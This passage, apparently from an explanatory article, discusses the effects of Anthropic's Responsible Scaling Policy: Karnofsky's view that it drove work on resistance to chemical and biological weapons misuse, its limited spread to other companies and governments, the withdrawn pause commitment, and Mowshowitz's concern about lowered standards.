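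The evidence that the policy changed Anthropic itself is stronger. Karnofsky believes that without something very like the RSP, the company would not have made its models as resistant to people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons. The work needed many teams with other priorities to cooperate, and a public goal gave them a reason to. Anthropic says that some other companies have since added similar protections. Karnofsky isn't sure that Anthropic's work on this resistance was the best use of so much effort.

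However, only the less demanding part of the idea spread. Companies now publish frameworks, and some governments require them. Karnofsky doesn't think any government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or a pause under set conditions. Many people took the promise to stop to be the point of the original policy, but it never became law, and Anthropic withdrew it before the condition for a pause had arisen.

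This kind of influence can also lower standards. Karnofsky hopes that other companies will adopt policies like the new RSP, because he thinks public goals and regular risk reports will achieve more than promises nobody intends to keep. Mowshowitz described the worry that other companies might see no reason to make a commitment that Anthropic can't make.
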